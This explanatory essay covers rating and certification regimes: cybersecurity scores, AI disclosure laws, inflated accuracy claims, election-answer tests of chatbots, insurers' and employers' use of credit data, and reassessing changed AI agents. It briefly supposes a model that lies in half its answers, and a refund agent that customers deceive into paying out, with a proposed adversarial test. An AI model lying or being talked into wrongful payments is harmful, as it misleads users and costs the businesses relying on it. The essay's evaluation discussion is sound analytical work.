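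### Ratings that companies never asked for

Cybersecurity ratings are a useful middle case between credit scores and AI trust scores, because they apply to companies and depend on technology that changes quickly. BitSight and SecurityScorecard, the best-known scorers, scan a company's systems over the internet for outdated software, badly configured servers, and traffic that suggests a computer is infected. BitSight turns the results into a number and SecurityScorecard into a grade from A to F. Insurers use these ratings to assess customers, and large companies use them to check suppliers.

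Most of the rated companies hadn't asked for a rating, and many complained about mistakes. A scanner has to infer which internet addresses belong to a company. It may include a guest Wi-Fi network, where visitors' infected laptops lower the host's rating. It may also include a business that the company sold years ago, so a supplier could lose a contract because of a server it no longer owned.

No law gave these companies the rights that borrowers have. In June 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce published principles that the main scorers and dozens of large companies had agreed on. Rated companies would be able to see their rating and the data behind it, dispute errors, and appeal. Scorers would explain their methods in general terms, give notice before changing them, and not let a company's rating depend on whether it was a customer. They would also protect details that could help an attacker.

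These promises resemble the duties in credit law, and the scorers did open their ratings to the companies they rate. But the principles set no fixed deadline for a correction and no penalty for ignoring one. When Fair Isaac and the bureaus changed their policy in 2000, a senator's spokesman told American Banker that a federal law was still necessary because a company can change its policy again. Cybersecurity scorers could change theirs too. There is no well-known equivalent of the FTC's study, so outsiders can't tell how many cybersecurity ratings contain serious errors.

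There is better evidence on whether such ratings predict breaches. A 2015 study led from the University of Michigan fitted a model to more than 1,000 reported incidents, using 258 externally visible measurements of organisations' networks. On cases not used to fit it, the model flagged about 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. In 2016 FICO bought the company that grew out of this work.

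That is strong ranking power, but it doesn't make a breach likely at any one flagged company. If 20 in every 1,000 companies have a breach each year, the model would flag 18 of those 20, along with 98 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 116 flagged companies, or about 16%, would have a breach. An insurer could use this result to set premiums, but a buyer that dropped every flagged supplier would mostly drop suppliers that weren't going to have a breach that year.

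SecurityScorecard says companies it grades F are 13.8 times as likely to have a breach as those it grades A. In 2022, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan found BitSight's ratings were correlated with the incidents in its own records. Outside scans don't detect staff training or backups, and researchers know only about the breaches that companies discover and report. Even so, these security ratings have a record of outcomes, which AI trust scores still lack.

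### What AI developers have to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, meaning one trained with an exceptional amount of computing power. In the report, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and state how involved outside evaluators were. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

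The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident of certain kinds that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer therefore has to report how it tested whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but not how often the model invents facts or fails to finish a task. The act does not require it to publish results from MASK or any similar test. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach and is due to take effect in January 2027.

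The EU's AI Act requires more detail but makes less of it public. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to document their evaluations, including the criteria, measures and results. This documentation goes to the EU's AI Office. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to information about its capabilities and limits. The instructions for high-risk systems will have to state the level of accuracy and how the developer measured it, but the EU has delayed this rule.

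These duties fall mainly on developers. California's act requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require evaluators to explain their methods or correct mistakes. The EU comes closest to regulating scorers, through its rules for the bodies that certify some high-risk systems. These bodies must be independent of the developer, and the developer must be able to appeal their decisions. A company that publishes a leaderboard or sells a private certificate has no such duties. If that company marks a product down by mistake, the developer has to rely on its contract with the company, ordinary commercial law, or public complaint.

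### Penalties for inflated accuracy

General consumer protection law already covers false claims about accuracy. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or less than one serious fabrication in 100,000 summaries. The Texas attorney general said this figure was probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed that if it advertised such a figure, it would explain what the figure meant and how it was calculated.

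The explanation matters because such a low rate is hard to establish. To support a claim of less than one in 100,000 by the 3 ÷ n rule, a company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no serious inventions. The definition of "critical" matters just as much, because a company can lower the rate by counting fewer mistakes as critical.

The FTC's 2025 case against Workado depended on what kind of writing the company's tool was tested on. The tool estimated whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and Workado advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC said that independent tests found it only 53% accurate on general writing, barely better than chance. The FTC also said that Workado had told customers it developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts, when the model worked well only on academic writing. The settlement barred Workado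 from making such claims without reliable evidence.

Workado's product was a kind of scorer, which suggests that the FTC could act against a company that exaggerated the accuracy of an AI trust score. But both cases depended on a company making a specific, checkable claim. If a scorer awards an "A" without saying what the grade predicts, a regulator has much less to check.

### A dispute over election answers

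A test before the US midterm elections of November 2026 shows why a scorer also has to disclose exactly what it tested. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (2026) reported on seven products in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, using questions taken from Google's search suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline or skip a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four, and ChatGPT's one in ten.

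Anthropic objected to the method. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that part of the test had used Anthropic's interface for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the website ordinary users see.

The two versions of Claude differ. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic's website adds instructions to each conversation and shows people who ask about voting a banner linking to a nonpartisan guide. Claude can also search the web when this feature is on. In Anthropic's own tests of more than 600 election questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time.

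Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 5% of the time when it searches and 40% of the time when it doesn't. On a website where it searches for 95% of questions, its error rate would be

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 6.8%.

With search off, the same model would be wrong 40% of the time. Both figures would be correct, but only the first would describe what voters saw.

The product was also changing. In mid-October, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic would connect Claude to an official source of voting information. An answer from early October might therefore be a poor guide to what a voter would have seen on Election Day. Anthropic's later review, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), concluded that its safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources, but many of Claude's own answers could still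 have been wrong.

An earlier test shows what better disclosure looks like. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) name the version of each model they tested in June. They say they asked each question once, with web search on, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which they warn may lack the safeguards of the consumer products. They chose ten states partly because the rules there had changed or were in dispute, so the error rates they found are probably higher than a national average.

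In their test, 12% of English answers were inaccurate or outdated, which is close to the nonprofit's 13.9%. Their headline figure of 29% is about twice the nonprofit's because it also includes the 16% of answers that were correct but left out something important. Readers can make this comparison only because both tests come with a definition of an error.

Both tests also found ChatGPT well ahead of Claude. In June, 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agreement between the tests makes it less likely that the nonprofit made a mistake, but it doesn't settle Anthropic's objection, because both tests used the developer interface at least in part. The nonprofit could settle the objection by publishing its results for the two interfaces separately, with the date and model version of each answer.

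### Disclosing a score without giving away the test

Disclosure can conflict with keeping test questions secret, which is one of the main defences against gaming. Scorers have been moving towards secrecy. Linford (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests*, reports that a widely followed AI index hid 60% of its tests in October.

Credit scoring suggests that much of the conflict between disclosure and secrecy is avoidable. Borrowers can see their data, their score and the main reasons for it, while FICO keeps its exact formula secret. An AI scorer could keep its current questions private and still publish what the test measures, how it marks answers, which version of the model it tested, the settings, the date and the margin of error. None of this would help a developer memorise the answers. The scorer could also publish old questions once it had replaced them, so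 outsiders could look for mistakes. Researchers found the faulty tasks in the airline customer-service test because they could read the tasks.

Appeals are harder to reconcile with secrecy. A borrower who disputes a late payment already knows whether they paid, but a developer can't tell whether a mark is wrong without seeing the question and the answer. Suppose a test has 500 private questions and each model fails 25 of them. Showing a developer its failures would reveal 5% of the test. If ten developers each failed different questions and shared what they saw, they would know half of it. Models often fail the same questions, so the leak would be smaller than that, but it would grow with every round of testing. Letting an independent reviewer see the disputed questions, with a duty to keep them secret, would avoid most of the problem.

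Appeals could also make scores too generous, because developers, like borrowers, would challenge only the mistakes that hurt them. Suppose a model lies in 500 of 1,000 answers and the scorer marks 5% of each kind wrongly. It counts 25 honest answers as lies and 25 lies as honest, so the errors cancel out and the measured rate of 50% is right. If the developer wins appeals over the 25 honest answers, the measured rate falls to 47.5%, although every correction was justified. To prevent this, the scorer would have to recheck a random sample of its other marks and adjust the score for the errors it found.

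When a credit bureau deletes an error, the consumer can ask it to notify lenders that recently received the faulty report. A disclosure law for AI scores could give developers the same right. A developer whose score was wrong would need it, because a hospital that rejected its product in March won't look at the score again in June.

The four duties in credit law mainly help the rated party. A lender doesn't need a law to find out whether a score is accurate, because it can compare the score with its own loans. A hospital that buys one AI system has no such record, so a law for AI scores should also require the scorer to publish how often systems with each grade have failed in use, or to state plainly that it doesn't know.

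## What happens when a score is used for decisions it was not built for?

A record of failures describes only the use in which it was collected. American insurers and employers used data that lenders had collected to predict repayment. Insurers checked the data against their own claims and built new scores from it, while employers mostly used it without a similar check.

### Insurers build their own scores

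Insurers had long checked a few credit facts, such as bankruptcies, before selling home insurance. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) reports that Fair Isaac released a score for home insurance in 1993 and one for car insurance in 1995. ChoicePoint introduced a rival car insurance score at about the same time, and some insurers developed their own.

An insurance score uses many of the same facts as a credit score. Its builder also compares two snapshots of the same people, but the second shows their insurance claims instead of missed payments.

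Most builders predict the loss ratio, which is the claims an insurer pays divided by the premiums it receives. Suppose customers with clean credit files pay $1 million in premiums and cost the insurer $600,000 in claims, a loss ratio of 0.6. Customers with several late payments also pay $1 million but cost $900,000, a ratio of 0.9. The premiums already allow for age, address and driving record, so those facts don't explain why the second group costs 50% more. In 2000 an actuary at MetLife reported that, for car insurance, customers with the worst values on a credit measure often had loss ratios roughly 50% higher than customers with the best values. For home insurance, they were often more than 90% higher.

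Insurers had a strong reason to adopt these scores, because an insurer that predicts claims better than its rivals can offer a lower price to the customers those rivals overcharge. By 2007 the fifteen largest car insurers all used credit data in this way. The state insurance regulators' association, NAIC (2024), cites a FICO estimate that about 95% of car insurers and 85% of home insurers use such scores where the law allows.

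### What the FTC found

Congress ordered the FTC's study in the same 2003 act that led to the Federal Reserve's study of credit scores. The FTC obtained data on about 1.4 million car insurance policies from five insurers, mostly for the year from July 2000, and divided the customers into ten equal groups by insurance score. For damage to other people's property, insurers paid nearly twice as much on the lowest-scoring tenth as on the highest. After the FTC allowed for age, driving record and other standard factors, insurers still paid 1.7 times as much on the lowest tenth. Low scorers made more claims, but their claims were larger only under the coverage that includes theft.

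The score is a poor guide to whether any one driver will make a claim. Even the lowest-scoring tenth of drivers made only about 12 collision claims a year per 100 cars, though that was more than twice the rate of the highest-scoring tenth.

Because insurers had supplied the policies, the FTC also looked at ChoicePoint's separate claims database. It showed a similar pattern for the same year. The link between scores and collision claims became much weaker in the following six months, which may mean that an insurance score goes out of date quickly.

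The FTC also estimated how using scores changed the claims that insurers would expect from each group:

| Group | Median score (percentile) | Change in predicted claims cost |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white | 54 | −1.6% |
| Asian | 52 | −4.9% |
| Hispanic | 32 | +4.2% |
| Black | 23 | +10.0% |

Only a small part of this came from the score acting as a stand-in for race. When the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its model, the increase for black customers fell from 10% to 8.9%, and for Hispanic customers from 4.2% to 3.5%. Scores also predicted claims within each group. The FTC tried several ways to build an equally predictive score with smaller differences between groups, but none worked.

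These are changes in predicted costs, not in what people paid. The Consumer Federation of America (2023), which wants states to ban the practice, estimates that drivers with poor credit pay 115% more than those with excellent credit. The FTC found a smaller gap of 70% in property damage claims. Insurers may therefore be charging low scorers more than their risk justifies, but the two figures come from different years and types of coverage, so they can't establish this.

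### A link without an agreed cause

Nobody has established why credit records predict car insurance claims. People who are careful with money may also be careful drivers. Drivers who are short of money may be distracted by worry or may claim for small dents that others would pay to fix themselves. People with low scores may also drive more miles per car, which insurers find hard to measure.

The FTC could test only one explanation, that low scorers spend less on car maintenance. If this were the main cause, the link should be much weaker for new cars, which have had little time to develop faults. Among the oldest cars, the lowest-scoring tenth of drivers cost 1.81 times as much as the highest-scoring tenth. Among the newest, they still cost 1.68 times as much, so maintenance can explain only a little of the difference.

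Consumer groups thought the missing explanation should have counted against the scores. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) and its allies argued that if insurers didn't have to show a connection, they could set prices by hair colour. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the FTC had shown that insurance scores predict claims, and nobody has shown this for hair colour. But an insurer that doesn't know why a score predicts claims can't tell when it will stop doing so. Suppose many careful drivers lose their jobs in a recession and their scores fall as a result. These drivers have become worse risks if financial stress causes accidents. But if carelessness causes both late payments and accidents, their risk hasn't changed, and the insurer will overcharge them until it refits its score to new claims.

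### Where states limit the practice

PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reported in April that California and Massachusetts ban the use of credit history in both car and home insurance, while Hawaii bans it for car insurance and Maryland for home insurance. Iowa, New York, Oklahoma and Pennsylvania were considering bans. Most states let insurers use scores based on credit history, but not as the only reason to refuse a customer or raise a price. NAIC's list of bans also includes Michigan, Nevada, Oregon and Utah because it counts partial limits. Oregon's limits in 2006, for example, protected only existing customers.

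Sources disagree about whether Michigan car insurers can use credit information to set prices, probably because the state's law distinguishes two kinds of score. The State of Michigan's *Consumer Protections* page says that since July 2020 car insurers may not set prices by "credit score". The Michigan Legislature defines a credit score as a number from 300 to 850 that measures credit risk, and separately defines an insurance score as one that predicts insurance losses, so a ban on using the first doesn't necessarily cover the second. Bankrate reports that insurers can still use credit information to set prices, while the Miami Herald reports that they can use a credit score only to decide which instalment plans to offer.

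Other states have tried to go further. Washington's insurance commissioner ordered a three-year ban in 2022, but a state court overturned it before it took effect. Illinois passed a car insurance law in August 2026 that bans "unfairly discriminatory" rates but does not specifically prohibit credit scores, according to the Daily Herald. Georgia's incoming commissioner, Keisha Waites, wants a ban.

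The R Street Institute's *Incoming insurance commissioner endorses premium-raising reforms* (2026) argues that banning the use of credit scores in car insurance in Georgia would raise prices for most drivers. The FTC's figures give this some support, since scores lowered predicted costs for 59% of customers, with a median fall of 13%, and raised them for the other 41%. R Street also suggests that bans make insurance markets unhealthy, but the evidence for this is weaker. The FTC compared how many drivers had to buy insurance through state-run programmes of last resort between 1996 and 2003. The share was higher in states that didn't allow scores, but it had been higher there before scores existed, and it changed in nearly the same way in both groups of states.

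### Employers use credit reports without a test

Employers who check an applicant's credit usually see a version of the credit report without a score. *No More Credit Score*, a 2016 study by Robert Clifford and Daniel Shoag, cites industry surveys in which 47% of employers screened applicants with credit checks.

The FTC's study has no equivalent for jobs, and the research is limited. Clifford and Shoag say that earlier work found no correlation between low credit scores and employees' performance. In 2010 an official of the credit bureau TransUnion told Oregon legislators that the company had no research linking credit reports to job performance or fraud. A 2012 study led by Jeremy Bernerth found that supervisors gave better performance ratings to people with higher credit scores, but it found no link between scores and misconduct at work, so it does not support checking credit to avoid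 hiring thieves.

A large employer could have run the same kind of test as an insurer by comparing the credit reports of everyone it hired in one year with their later dismissals, thefts or performance ratings. Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Humble Machines*, point out that distrusting someone with a loan doesn't necessarily imply anything about how trustworthy they are elsewhere. Insurance claims show that a credit record can be informative outside lending, but an employer can't know whether it predicts conduct or performance at work without checking.

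### What happened when states banned the checks

Washington passed the first state limit on employers' credit checks in 2007, and nine more states had followed by 2016. Legislators hoped to help people with poor credit, particularly black applicants, find work. Many of these laws exempt financial and managerial jobs.

Bans on employer credit checks seem to have helped some neighbourhoods but hurt some groups of workers. A later version of *No More Credit Score* (Ballance, Clifford and Shoag) found that employment rose among residents of the neighbourhoods with the lowest average scores, with the largest gains in higher-paid and government jobs. But employers also began to ask for more education and experience. An earlier version (Shoag, 2016) concluded that the bans left black workers, people under 22 and people with mid-to-low scores relatively worse off.

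A study by Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson, summarised in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, found that bans on employer credit checks made black job-seekers about 7% to 15% less likely to find work in a given period. Black workers who did find work were also three percentage points more likely to leave or lose the job soon afterwards. *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (Cortés, Glover and Tasci, 2019) found that job advertisements fell by 5.5% in the affected occupations. The fall was larger in counties where many people had poor credit, and smaller in occupations where employers had other ways to judge applicants.

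These results can all be true, because Ballance and colleagues measured neighbourhoods while Bartik and Nelson measured black workers. Employment in a low-scoring neighbourhood can rise while its black residents do worse, if employers hire more of the other residents. Bartik and Nelson argue that employers already had less reliable information about black applicants, so a good credit report helped these applicants more. They suggest that without the reports, employers relied more on assumptions about black applicants as a group.

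The rise in early departures is indirect evidence that credit reports had helped employers judge who would suit a job. It isn't proof, because employers may also have treated these workers worse after hiring them. The drop in advertisements shows that employers valued credit reports, but it doesn't show that they were right to do so.

A ban on AI certificates could have a similar side effect. Buyers who couldn't check certificates might choose the best-known developer, which would hurt small companies with good products.

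### What an AI certificate covers

A test of an AI agent covers one model version with a particular set of instructions and tools, in the languages the scorer chose. A credit score changes as lenders report new payments, but if the developer changes the agent, a certificate based on the test stays the same until somebody withdraws or renews it.

A new model can be more honest overall and still do worse on one test, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 did on MASK. New tools matter even if the model stays the same, because an agent that could do no worse than give wrong advice may now be able to delete a file or spend money. Adding a language brings in users whose requests the scorer never tested.

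Retesting everything after each small change would be expensive, and a developer might delay a useful safety fix to avoid that cost. Certifiers therefore need a rule for deciding which changes require retesting.

### When to reassess a changed system

AIUC-1 relies mainly on its schedule of yearly certificates and quarterly tests. The schedule is easy to enforce, but a developer that replaces its model the day after a test could run the new one for about three months before the next test.

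The EU's AI Act treats a high-risk system as new, and requires a new assessment, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the law or alters the system's intended purpose. Developers can make routine updates without delay if they described them in advance and the original assessment covered them, but this exemption also rewards developers for listing as many future changes as they can. The rule will have little practical effect until the delayed duties for high-risk systems begin.

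Ferrario proposes a more precise test. A system remains the same only if three things stay the same:

- its function, meaning what it is designed to do
- its "trustworthiness profile", a documented list of commitments on matters such as accuracy, safety and fairness
- its "trustworthiness level", the combined measure described earlier

The level moves in steps so that small fluctuations don't trigger a reassessment. Suppose the top level requires at least 95% accuracy and no more than one safety violation in 1,000 tasks. A fall in accuracy from 97% to 96% would not change the system's level, but a fall to 94% would lower it and trigger a reassessment. Several small declines would do the same if together they brought accuracy below 95%.

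The same test can show whether evidence about one product applies to another. In Ferrario's example, a vendor offers two equally accurate face-recognition systems for airports but charges much more for the faster one. If speed is among the documented commitments, the two systems may count as different. If it isn't, and they match on everything else, a certificate for one could cover the other, and the buyer has less reason to pay extra.

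Ferrario offers this as a way of thinking about audits and hasn't tried it on real systems. The result depends on who writes the commitments and sets the levels, and a developer would prefer wide levels that its product rarely leaves. It also depends on how broadly the function is described. Almost everything a language model does is "generating text from prompts", so under that description an AI tutor and an AI debt collector would have the same function.

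### A support chatbot starts issuing refunds

Suppose a developer gets a certificate for a chatbot that answers questions about online orders. In 1,000 test conversations the chatbot gave 20 wrong answers, an error rate of 2%. Six months later, the developer sells an agent based on it and shows buyers the same certificate:

| | Certified chatbot | Agent now on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
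| Tools | Looks up orders | Looks up orders and issues refunds |
| Languages | English | English and Spanish |
| Typical failure | A wrong answer | A wrong payment |

A shop buys the agent to handle 100,000 refund requests a year. If the error rate is still 2%, which nobody has tested, the agent will make 2,000 errors. The chatbot's 2,000 wrong answers might have cost the shop $5 each in staff time, or $10,000 in total. If each of the agent's errors pays out $60 that the shop didn't owe, the total is $120,000, twelve times as much for the same error rate.

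People also have a new reason to deceive the agent, because it can issue refunds. If 1,000 customers falsely report a missing parcel, and 30% of them get an average refund of $150, the shop loses another $45,000. Nobody could have predicted that 30% from the chatbot's tests, because the chatbot could not issue refunds.

Under AIUC-1's timetable, the next quarterly tests could find the problem if AIUC knew about the refund tool and tested it. Under the EU's definition, issuing refunds would probably be a change of purpose, but an online shop's refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the developer wouldn't need a new assessment. Under Ferrario's test, the agent would count as a new system if the certificate had described its function as "answers questions about orders". If the description had been "handles customer service", the function would appear unchanged, and the decision would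 depend on whether the commitments mentioned payments.

The shop could ask for a test of the refund tool alone. If about 3,000 varied attempts to get an undeserved refund all failed, the 3 ÷ n rule implies that such attempts probably succeed less than 0.1% of the time. The test should use the new model and include requests in Spanish.

The developer could also do what insurers did with credit records. It could pool refund records from many shops, find out which of the chatbot's original tests predict wrongful payments, and build a new score from those tests. Until somebody does this, an insurer shouldn't base the refund agent's premium on the chatbot's certificate, and its policy should require the customer to report any new tool before switching it on.
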